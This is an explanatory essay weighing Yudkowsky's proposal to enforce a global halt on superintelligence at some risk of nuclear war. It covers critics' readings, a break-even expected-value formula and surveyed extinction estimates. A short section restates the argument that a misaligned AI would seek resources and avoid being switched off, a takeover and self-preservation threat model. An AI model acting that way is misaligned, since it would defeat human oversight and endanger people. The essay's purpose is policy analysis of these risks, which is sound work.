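# Whether preventing AI extinction justifies accepting a risk of nuclear war

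## What has been proposed, and what it does not say

Superintelligence is AI much more capable than humans at all or nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Some people who study the prospect expect that anyone who builds it with anything like present methods will lose control of it, and that it will then kill everyone on Earth. A few of them want governments to ban its development worldwide and, if diplomacy fails, to bomb any data center that breaks the ban, even when the country that owns it might retaliate with nuclear weapons. They argue that it makes sense to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent extinction, because humanity could survive a nuclear war.

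The best-known advocate of this position is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI whose organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has drafted a treaty for such a ban. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay he posted online on 13 April 2026, summarizes his reasons. To build a modern AI, engineers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system starts to talk like a person, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will go on to do. Learning to control something much smarter than its makers would take trial and error, as new engineering usually does. Yudkowsky worries that the first serious error would leave nobody alive to try again.

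### The halt, and the ideas behind the comparison

He wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, backed by state force against violators. In 2023 he described it as a ceiling on the computing power that anyone, including governments and militaries, may use to train an AI system. The ceiling would be lowered over the years as better algorithms got more out of the same hardware. In the 2026 version, all the expensive specialized chips that train and run large AIs would be kept in a limited number of data centers under international supervision.

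A ban in one country would be nearly worthless on this view, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people everywhere else. Yudkowsky argues that stopping five percent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, whereas closing one coal plant does slightly reduce global warming. Because he thinks a single violator could kill everyone, his plan includes the enforcement strike, a conventional (non-nuclear) military attack on a data center that violates the halt.

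The comparison also depends on distinguishing extinction from catastrophe. A catastrophe can kill most people and still leave survivors who plant crops, have children and perhaps rebuild, whereas AI extinction is the death of all humans, caused by AI that people cannot control. Philosophers disagree about how much that difference matters. Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of Yudkowsky, classifies their views in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025). Some hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, so the last death is no worse than the ones before it. Others think it is also bad because it prevents everything humanity might have gone on to do.

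The usual way to weigh one risk against another is to compare expected values, which are calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. By this measure, a plan that is certain to kill five people is better than one with a one-in-ten chance of killing a hundred, because the second plan's expected number of deaths is ten. Whether one should always go by expected value is a separate question, and a hard one when the outcomes are this large.

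### The article in TIME

On 29 March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in TIME. An open letter had just asked AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky had not signed it. He thought a pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and that making superintelligence safe could take thirty years.

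The passage that made the article notorious comes near the end. Yudkowsky asks governments to track every GPU sold (the chips that do most AI training). If a country outside the agreement is assembling a large cluster of them, he says the others should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wants states to tell each other explicitly that preventing AI extinction is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". The nuclear powers in the alliance should say openly that they will "run some risk of nuclear exchange" if curbing large training runs requires it.

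A nuclear exchange is the use of nuclear weapons by at least two states against each other, and a full one involves most of a large arsenal. Yudkowsky uses the word "full" when he ranks the two disasters, but not when he talks about running a risk. Several of his critics have wrongly applied it to the risk as well.

Many readers took the passage as a call to use nuclear weapons on countries that would not sign. This misreading was common enough that by 2 April an anonymous contributor to Twitter's fact-checking program had proposed a correction to one post, writing that Yudkowsky calls for treaties to stop rogue states and does not call for nuclear strikes (Birdwatch Archive, *Birdwatch Note*, 2023).

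Yudkowsky had already explained, on 31 March, that the strikes he has in mind are conventional. The nuclear risk in the passage comes from retaliation, because the allies bomb a data center even though its owner is a nuclear power and threatens to strike back. He says he sees no need to give up the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons. In 2026 he went further, calling the taboo one of the great triumphs of the postwar era, and wrote that a conventional missile would do quite well against a data center.

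Yudkowsky conceded to his critics that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and that an alliance that announces it will strike a non-signatory is doing something extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. It is a partial precedent at best, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the possibility of nuclear retaliation is the difficulty here. He called his plan a last resort, but he did not expect anyone to adopt it and said he expected everyone to die.

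### Three different claims

People who discuss the passage tend to conflate three claims: that extinction is worse than nuclear war, that some risk of nuclear war is worth taking to prevent extinction, and that an actual nuclear war would be worth the deaths if it prevented extinction.

Surgery offers a parallel. Almost everyone thinks that dying is worse than losing a leg, but that opinion doesn't commit anyone to having an operation. A patient who agrees to an operation with a small risk of losing the leg must also judge how likely the disease is to kill, how well the operation works and how often it goes wrong. The patient would want to be much surer of the diagnosis before agreeing to an amputation, because losing the leg would then be certain.

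The claim that extinction is worse than nuclear war is by far the easiest of the three to defend, at least if the war leaves survivors. Even Torres, who sees no loss in extinction beyond the deaths and suffering, grants that a catastrophe that killed everyone would be the worst possible, because no other could kill as many people.

How much follows from the ranking depends on what one believes about AI. If everyone will certainly die without the halt and the halt will certainly save them, the ranking alone makes a nuclear war with survivors preferable, and someone who accepts the ranking has little reason to resist the other two claims, moral limits aside. Yudkowsky comes close to believing that everyone will die without the halt. In TIME he describes everyone's death as "the obvious thing that would happen." If the chance of AI extinction is instead one in ten, extinction is still worse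 than nuclear war, and a small risk of war may still be worth running. But a war certain to kill half of humanity would take about five times as many lives, among people now alive, as it could be expected to save. Yudkowsky can therefore move easily from one claim to another, while a reader who thinks AI extinction unlikely sees gaps between them.

The passage in the article asserts the ranking and the willingness to run some risk, but not that an actual war would be worth it. The addendum of 31 March comes closer to that claim, because it considers certain retaliation, which is much more than "some risk". Yudkowsky imagines that Russia is building a large GPU farm, and that Britain, the United States and China have come to believe that large training runs could annihilate their own populations. He writes that those three countries would not think it in their interest to let Russia go ahead,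 even if Russia were certain to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Yet he frames this as a prediction about governments that hold such a belief, and adds that it would be true even if they were mistaken and the GPU farm were harmless. He wants to keep Russia from mistakenly expecting the allies to back down. The case endorses war only if one also thinks that the allies' belief is correct, as he plainly does.

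### The deleted reply

Yudkowsky was blunter on Twitter. Three days after the article came out, someone said he had alluded to nuclear risk and asked how many people are allowed to die to prevent AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks, which many expect to lead to superintelligence). He answered that there should be enough survivors, in close contact, to form "a viable reproductive population, with room to spare", and that they should have a sustainable food supply. As long as that held, he said, there was still a chance of reaching the stars someday. He later deleted the reply because he worried that some people would think he was advocating a nuclear first strike.

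Torres quotes the reply in *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, a 2023 Truthdig essay on the movement around Yudkowsky, and calculates how many deaths Yudkowsky would seem to allow. Estimates of the smallest population that could sustain the species range from about 150 people to about 40,000. Subtracting the higher figure from a world population of 8,054,000,000 gives 8,053,960,000 deaths.

That number is a little unfair to him, because he asked for room to spare and a food supply. He was describing the point past which a war would be as final as extinction, not recommending that anyone go near it. Still, the question was how many deaths are *allowed*, and he named no limit short of that point. His reply seems to claim at least that an actual nuclear war, even an enormously deadly one, would be worth it to prevent AI extinction. His reason for deleting the reply concerns who would fire first,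 so it doesn't change his judgment about how many deaths would be acceptable.

In the reply, Torres also attributes to Yudkowsky a premise that the article never states, namely that humanity would survive a full nuclear exchange. The attribution is reasonable, since the ranking makes little sense without that premise.

### The later statements

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with an online supplement answering readers' questions. Under *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* they argue that states would mostly comply because they would fear for their own survival. A leader might gamble on superintelligence if it offered a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but they deny that the odds are anything like that. If a state presses ahead anyway, they argue, military force may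 be necessary. They write that if any cause could justify limited military action, "or even war, if a non-compliant nation chooses to ...", then saving the human race ought to.

Here the authors do accept an actual war, in a published text they have not withdrawn. They do not say whether the war may be nuclear, though the sentence does not rule it out. They also assume that the force would save the human race, so a war that only delayed superintelligence by some years would need a different defense.

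The April 2026 essay gives the most concrete case. In its scenario, North Korea, which Yudkowsky takes to have around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. Diplomats tell the North Korean government that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that the data center will be destroyed with conventional weapons unless it is shut down. If diplomacy failed and the strike went ahead, North Korea might respond with the first nuclear weapon of the conflict. Yudkowsky doubts that it would, because this would end badly for North Korea and its leaders probably know that. But he does not think fear of someone's "possible first use" should lead the rest of the world to let them break an arrangement that protects all life on Earth.

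This claim about risk is more modest than the one he made in 2023. Fifty bombs could kill a very large number of people, but a full exchange between great powers would involve many more bombs. The halt in this story is also already working, since the great powers have joined it, the chips are under supervision, and one small state is the only exception. A strike might therefore plausibly restore the ban. None of that applies if a great power has stayed outside the agreement and is building openly, as Russia is in the 2023 example. Someone could consistently accept the North Korean case and reject the Russian one.

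### How critics have read him

VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* runs separate claims together. The headline concerns how Yudkowsky ranks nuclear war against advanced AI, but the text wrongly says he asked the world to threaten to nuke countries that keep researching AI. It also calls him willing to kill potentially billions of people. He has since complained that the phrase "nuking datacenters", which circulates as a quotation from him, is a fabrication.

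The VICE piece does make a real argument. It uses the example of the United States and China bombing each other's data centers, and argues that any such strike would start a war, "full stop". If that is right, "some risk" is a euphemism, because being willing to take an action that is nearly certain to start a war is much the same as being willing to have the war. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that he wants both countries inside the agreement, acting together against a holdout. The VICE example therefore does not fit his proposal, but that does not show that a strike on Russia would be any safer.

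Torres, in Truthdig, is more careful about the text and acknowledges that Yudkowsky proposes only conventional first strikes. Torres then asks why this matters if the result is a nuclear war that kills more than eight billion people. It affects the odds of such a war, even though it would not matter to the dead. A nuclear first strike makes the use of nuclear weapons certain, whereas after a conventional strike the other government may decide against using them. Torres's question therefore has force against the claim that an actual war would be worth it, but as a reply to the claim that some risk is worth running, it assumes the outcome whose probability is in dispute. Torres also describes the article as supporting strikes even at the risk of a "full nuclear exchange", where the word "full" is misplaced.

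Carelessness explains only part of this. Richard Ngo, in *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (2023), published three days after the article, explains why such exchanges go wrong. Some people expect listeners to judge a statement apart from its implications, but in policy debates most listeners hear a value judgment as support for some action. The claim that extinction is worse than nuclear war is close to a truism in a seminar, but readers will take it as a plan in a magazine article that also calls for airstrikes. There is some justification for reading Yudkowsky's ranking by itself, as a seminar would, but he was proposing policy in that passage and put the ranking next to the airstrikes himself.

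Neither he nor his critics provide a figure. "Some risk" could mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war or a one-in-three chance, and a person who would accept the lower risk might well refuse the higher one.

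## The comparison written as a formula

Deciding how large "some risk" may be requires comparing how many people are likely to die with an enforced halt and without one. The simplest version of this comparison counts only people now alive and treats every death as equally bad.

### The derivation

Let p be the probability of AI extinction if there is no enforced halt. AI extinction would kill everyone, so the expected fraction of people now alive who die from it is also p. With about eight billion people alive, a p of 10 percent means 800 million expected deaths.

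With the halt, enforcement may or may not lead to a nuclear war. Let q be the probability of nuclear war that enforcement adds. If no such war happens, which has probability 1 − q, AI is still somewhat dangerous, because someone may build superintelligence in secret or the treaty may fall apart after a few decades. Let r be the fraction of p that the halt removes. The remaining danger is p(1 − r), so a halt that removes 30 percent of a 10 percent danger leaves 7 percent.

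If the war does happen, it kills a fraction d of living people. AI may still kill the survivors later, with probability s, which makes the expected loss in this branch d + (1 − d)s. Weighting each branch by its probability gives the expected loss with the halt:

(1 − q) × p(1 − r) + q × [d + (1 − d)s]

The halt is better when this total is less than p. Subtracting p(1 − r) from both sides turns that condition into:

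q × [d + (1 − d)s − p(1 − r)] < p × r

The right-hand side is the benefit of the halt, the amount of AI danger it removes. The left-hand side is the harm, the probability of the added war multiplied by how much worse the outcome is if the war comes. The subtraction inside the brackets accounts for the danger from AI that the people killed by the war would have faced anyway, even under the halt.

Dividing p × r by the expression in brackets gives the break-even risk, the largest q at which the halt still has the better expected value.

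The formula leaves out the risk of nuclear war that exists whatever anyone does about AI, but this makes fairly little difference to the result. If there were a 10 percent chance of nuclear war with or without the halt, the break-even risk would fall by a tenth or less.

Solving for q is useful because people may be confident that the probability of an untried policy starting a war is above or below some threshold, even though nobody can measure it. Work on extinction risk sometimes uses the same method. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for instance, calculates how much the long-run future must be worth before a year of scientific progress does more harm than good. Such break-even figures are only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate them, and those estimates can differ widely. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put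 the added extinction risk at about 1 in 625,000 a year, which means the future must be worth at least 19,000 years of life at today's population and living standards. Domain experts put the risk about 150 times higher, which lowers the requirement to between 95 and 472 years.

### Three cases

The inputs below are illustrative. All three cases assume that a nuclear war would kill 60 percent of living people. They also set s equal to p(1 − r), so survivors of the war face the same danger from AI as people living under a halt that holds.

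The first example is a person who thinks AI extinction is unlikely and the halt is easy to evade, so p is 1 percent and r is 10 percent. Without the halt, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, and the halt prevents 8 million of them. A war would add about 4.8 billion deaths. The break-even risk is 8 million divided by 4.8 billion, or about 0.17 percent. If enforcing the halt adds more than about a 1 in 600 chance of nuclear war, this person should oppose it.

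With p at 10 percent and r at 30 percent, the halt prevents 240 million expected deaths and a war would add about 4.5 billion. The break-even risk rises to about 5.4 percent, or one chance in 19.

The last case is close to Yudkowsky's view of the danger, with p at 95 percent and r at 50 percent. Dividing as before gives a break-even risk of about 151 percent. No probability is that high, so the halt leads to fewer expected deaths even if war is certain. The war kills 60 percent of people, and AI can be expected to kill 47.5 percent of the survivors, which is another 19 percent of the original population. The expected death toll is therefore 79 percent, compared with 95 percent without the halt.

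| p | r | Benefit of the halt (p × r) | Extra loss if war comes | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 59.5% | 0.17% |
| 10% | 30% | 3% | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| 95% | 50% | 47.5% | 31.5% | None: the halt wins at any q |

When p is small, the break-even risk is roughly p × r ÷ d, so halving either p or r halves it. If a war killed 10 percent of people instead of 60, the break-even risk would be about six times as large, or about 32 percent in the second case.

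### How much survivability matters

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, quotes a short version of the comparison from Yudkowsky and Soares's book: "data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons." In the formula, the claim that nuclear war is survivable and extinction is not means only that d is less than 1, which doesn't settle whether the halt is worth the risk.

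Accepting some risk of nuclear war can be justified even if the war would kill everyone, because a small chance of everyone dying can be worth accepting to escape a larger one. In the second case, assuming that a nuclear war would kill everyone lowers the break-even risk only from 5.4 percent to 3.2 percent, whereas going from the first case to the second multiplies the break-even risk by 32. Whether humanity would survive a nuclear war therefore matters much less in this calculation than p and r.

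Of these two, r gets much less attention. If the halt does nothing to lower the danger, r is zero and so is the break-even risk, however high p may be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar result for countries racing to build AGI. In its model of a nuclear standoff, the more destructive a war would be, the more a country must stand to gain before a first strike makes sense. In its model of the AGI race, a more destructive disaster gives a country no more reason to hold back, because waiting does not lower the chance of the disaster. An enforced halt is supposed to lower that chance, but whether it would is an empirical question that a high p cannot settle.

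Survivability does matter for the claim that an actual war would be worth it. If the war killed everyone, a certain war could never be better than a probable extinction. With d at 60 percent and r at 50 percent, a certain war becomes preferable once p passes 75 percent. At a p of 50 percent, the break-even risk of war is already about 56 percent, so a person can accept a probable war without being nearly certain of extinction. Someone who is nearly certain would accept the war itself, because on this view most of the people it killed would have died anyway.

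That conclusion also depends on s. The third case assumes that the war leaves the survivors much safer from AI than they would have been without a halt. If they instead face the original 95 percent danger, because the war destroyed the treaty but not the knowledge of how to build superintelligence, the expected loss in a war is 98 percent. A war that is certain to happen is then worse than doing nothing, although the break-even risk of war is still about 94 percent. In the first two cases s hardly matters, because p is low.

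It is unclear whether a war would raise or lower s. It might destroy the factories that make advanced chips and so delay superintelligence by decades. But a commenter on the online post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* describes a war that wrecks the NATO economies and their chip supply, after which China dominates the world and powerful AI arrives anyway.

### What the formula leaves out

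The formula's most obvious omission is everyone not yet born. If their lives count, extinction is a far greater loss than eight billion deaths, but so is any nuclear war from which humanity never recovers.

The formula also counts deaths rather than years of life lost. Someone who dies in a war in 2030 counts the same as someone AI would have killed in 2050, though the first loses twenty more years. And it treats everyone who escapes both war and AI as saved, although they will eventually die of other causes.

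The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases an argument on that last point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He too counts only existing people, but he measures their life expectancy. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He calculates that they would have about 1,400 if superintelligence went well and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately therefore raises life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any extinction risk p below about 97 percent.

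This threatens the case for the halt even if the halt carries no risk of war. If p is 95 percent, and the other 5 percent means that superintelligence arrives and goes well, people can expect 70 more years on average without a halt, compared with 40 under a permanent halt that worked perfectly. But this result depends on both the enormous lifespans and valuing the 1,400th year as much as the 41st. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall from 97 percent to 33 percent. Many people who understood these averages would still refuse a 95 percent chance of imminent death for a 5 percent chance of living for centuries. Bostrom offers this only as a first model. His later models include the option of delaying while safety research progresses, and in them waiting a few years is often better when the initial risk is substantial.

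Economists who weigh similar benefits can reach nearly the opposite conclusion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that accepting a one-off extinction risk from transformative AI makes sense only if the risk is below 0.28 percent. If the risk instead grows with humanity's consumption, accepting it never makes sense. The gap between 0.28 percent and 97 percent is too wide to treat the forgone benefits of AI as a small correction. Their value has to be argued for separately, and a twenty-year halt gives up much less of it than a permanent one.

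AI could also cause a nuclear war even if there is no halt. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. American forces began planning to act on it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on anonymous sources. They called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo (see also *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026). One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war." Boarding a ship is far from a nuclear exchange, but such an error could set one off.

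If a halt lowered this kind of risk, q would have to be a net figure, the war risk that enforcement adds minus the war risk that the halt removes. q could be negative, in which case the halt would save lives by reducing both the extinction risk and the war risk. But a ban on superintelligence would not have prevented the error about the ship, because an existing chatbot made it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also worry about current systems, which could speed up escalation and flood leaders with information in a crisis. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed as the ways AI may already make war more likely. Of these, a halt would most reduce arms racing.

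The race could also lead to strikes on data centers. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to deny AGI to their rivals. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that a new American policy study raises the option of attacking Chinese data centers to keep China from reaching AGI first. Because these attacks would not involve a treaty, some of the danger that critics attribute to the halt should also be counted as a risk of the race, though nobody knows how much.

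The formula also leaves out outcomes that many people would consider nearly as bad as extinction, since p covers only extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models when self-interested states would agree to a moratorium, uses a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. That figure is well above the median forecast for extinction alone because it includes outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. The formula also compares an enforced halt only with no halt at all. A ban that relied on sanctions and control of the chip supply might remove less of the danger from AI but add so little risk of war that it would be better than either option.

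Finally, the formula leaves out moral limits on what a government may do to some people to save others. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five, even though more people would live. Someone could accept every figure in the third case and still believe that no state may bring a nuclear war on people who never agreed to the risk.

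## How likely AI extinction is, and what to do when estimates disagree

Estimates of p, the probability of AI extinction without an enforced halt, range from a fraction of 1 percent to more than 99 percent. All are judgments, because there are no past cases to count. What a figure means depends on who gave it and which question they were answering.

### Individual estimates

The highest figures come from people who have spent years warning about AI. *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile, reports that when Yudkowsky first met the reporter, he put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at above 95 percent, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety at above 80, and Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI pursue the goals its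 makers intend, at 46.

Lists like this one mix different outcomes. Christiano's 46 percent was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most humans would die in those years at 20 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a halt, cites two estimates that are not specifically about human extinction. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio sees a 20 percent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic," and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization."

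Even the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. To derive p from it, one also needs the probability that somebody will build superintelligence if no enforced halt prevents it, and they think somebody will.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

The most often quoted figure, 5 percent, comes from a survey in the fall of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, 15 percent of those contacted. Nearly all participants got one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

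| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the people who were asked the narrower question gave higher answers, and the gap between the means is larger than chance would easily explain. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to picture. If a change of wording can double the median, estimates of 5 and 10 percent should not lead to very different conclusions.

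The survey also counts a world in which machines permanently rule over living humans. In that respect it overstates p, which covers only the death of everyone. It may understate p in another respect, because respondents could assume that governments would step in, whereas p is the probability if no enforced halt comes.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the main threats to humanity's existence. The most alarmed researchers may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in 2025 for the group behind the survey, answers that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress." The median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. These points address the concern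 fairly well, though the second also means that the 5 percent figure partly reflects the views of people who had hardly considered the matter.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 superforecasters and experts together for a tournament that ran from June to October and rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. One question was how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, or reduce it to fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts, according to a summary by Hadshar and the institute. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that even after months of debate, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

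These numbers were low partly because participants doubted that very capable AI would arrive in time. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked them to suppose that AGI had arisen by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent.

Those conditional answers have held up better than the headline ones, because the forecasters badly underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent probability, and experts 8.6 percent, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they did in July 2025. The participants who did best on the short-run questions held no consistent view of long-run risk, so the experts' better forecast doesn't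 show that their greater pessimism about extinction is also right. The expert sample was also skewed. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the tournament report as finding that about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

The institute later chose 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them look for the source of their disagreement. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group changed its estimate much. Much of the disagreement was about timing, since the groups were far closer on the chance that AI would do humanity severe harm of some kind over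 the next thousand years, which the skeptics put at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent.

### Estimates from 2026

The best recent forecasts are for a catastrophe milder than extinction, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates from a standing panel surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for a catastrophe of this size. If that ratio still holds, the panel's 10 percent implies an extinction risk of 2 or 3 percent,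 though this is a rough inference that combines forecasts from two different groups.

Estimates from other samples are much higher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a version of the 2023 survey question. Even before the event began, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. The question specified that AI development would continue unimpeded, which brings it closer to p, but people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are not representative of any broader group.

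In November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, also put the question in its original wording to 241 language models. The middle 90 percent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while the same share of the human researchers had ranged from 0 to 70. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published polls. If so, their agreement adds no evidence, and someone who asks a chatbot for p will get a false impression of consensus.

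A person could therefore cite a serious panel for almost any p between 0.1 and 20 percent. No such panel puts p near 100 percent, so that estimate has to rest on the argument for it.

### Why the highest estimates are so high

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training selects an AI for how it behaves in training, so its eventual goals are largely accidental. Very few of the goals it might have would involve keeping humans alive, but almost any large goal would be easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the AI off. If the AI is also much smarter than people, they expect it to win any conflict.

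The estimate also depends on a forecast of how people will behave. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) cites an April 2022 online post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of controlling AI, "or even try very hard." Someone who accepted all his claims about the technology but expected governments and companies to take more care could arrive at a noticeably lower p.

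The argument for AI extinction has several steps, so a high overall probability requires high confidence in each. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step for AI systems capable of planning and strategy. As Hadshar reports, he gave 65 percent to such systems becoming feasible by 2070, 80 percent to strong incentives to build them, 40 percent to safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and 65 percent to some of them seeking power in very damaging ways. Multiplying these gives about 14 percent. Two more steps, from damage to the loss of all human control and from there to an existential catastrophe, reduced his estimate to 5 percent, though he later raised it to above 10 percent. For six steps to give an overall probability of 95 percent, they would have to average more than 99 percent.

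Yudkowsky calls this way of estimating the multiple-stage fallacy. People who split an event into many steps tend to give each a middling probability and forget that if the early steps happen, the later ones become more likely. They also leave out other routes to the same result. He is right that enough steps will make anything look improbable. But his objection is a reason to think 5 percent might be too low, not a reason to think the risk is close to 99 percent.

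*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces a criticism by Mechanize, a company with a financial stake in automating work with AI. Mechanize calls Yudkowsky's case for extinction unfalsifiable because bad behavior by AI systems is taken to confirm it, while good behavior is taken to mean that the systems are not yet smart enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that the lack of a safe test is what worries him. Even so, if current evidence can hardly affect the argument, the 99 percent estimate cannot have come from that evidence.

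Critics also doubt the last step, that losing control of AI would lead to extinction. Skeptics in the 2022 tournament thought killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, and pointed out that millions of people live in remote places where an AI would have little reason to go after them. Others replied that an AI might use up resources people need or make the Earth uninhabitable, even without aiming to kill anyone. A reader could reasonably think that people are likely to lose control of AI but unlikely to go extinct as a result.

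### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to ignore all these figures. Their paper *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that none of the ways of arriving at a probability is reliable for AI extinction. An insurer can price a driver's policy from records of many similar drivers, but no past cases resemble AI extinction. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids because they understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, and a good record on ordinary questions does not show that someone can judge the probability of very rare events.

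Scoring forecasts for accuracy barely separates people who gave different low probabilities to an event that did not happen. A common method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 3 percent chance, another gives it 0.38 percent, and it does not happen. Their penalties are 0.0009 and 0.000014, both close to the perfect score of zero, although the first forecaster thought the event about eight times as likely. It would take a long series of similar questions to tell which of them was better, and there is no such series for human extinction.

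Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk of extinction turns out to be negligible. An enforced halt fails that test, because in that case a strike to enforce it would risk war for no benefit.

A government can't avoid guessing, because policy decisions are, as AI Impacts puts it, already bets on guesses about the future. A state that lets development continue because p is unreliable is acting as though p were small, and bad evidence about p does not make it small. The lack of past cases is a problem for q as well, since there is no record of airstrikes on the data centers of nuclear powers. Someone who dismisses every estimate of p for that reason can't then confidently claim that a strike would start a nuclear war.

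The value of p also doesn't need to be precise, or even very large, to matter. Under American aviation rules, a fault capable of destroying an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable." Catastrophe there can mean something much smaller than extinction. *New paper*, which announced the study of 272 experts that the article covers, gives a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as examples. With eight billion people alive, even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent comes to 30 million expected deaths, a risk no other industry would be allowed to run.

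This is a very good argument for regulating AI. It is a weaker argument for enforcement strikes, because a regulator who finds an airliner unsafe can ground it without endangering anyone. A 10 percent chance of nuclear war would be intolerable by the same standards.

### The optimizer's curse

A person willing to work with rough estimates should still expect the policy that looks best to do worse than estimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose ten policies are equally good, and an analyst's estimate of each is off by a random amount, too high as often as too low. The policy with the highest estimate will be the one with the largest error in its favor. If the errors follow a bell curve, that estimate will on average be about one and a half standard deviations too high.

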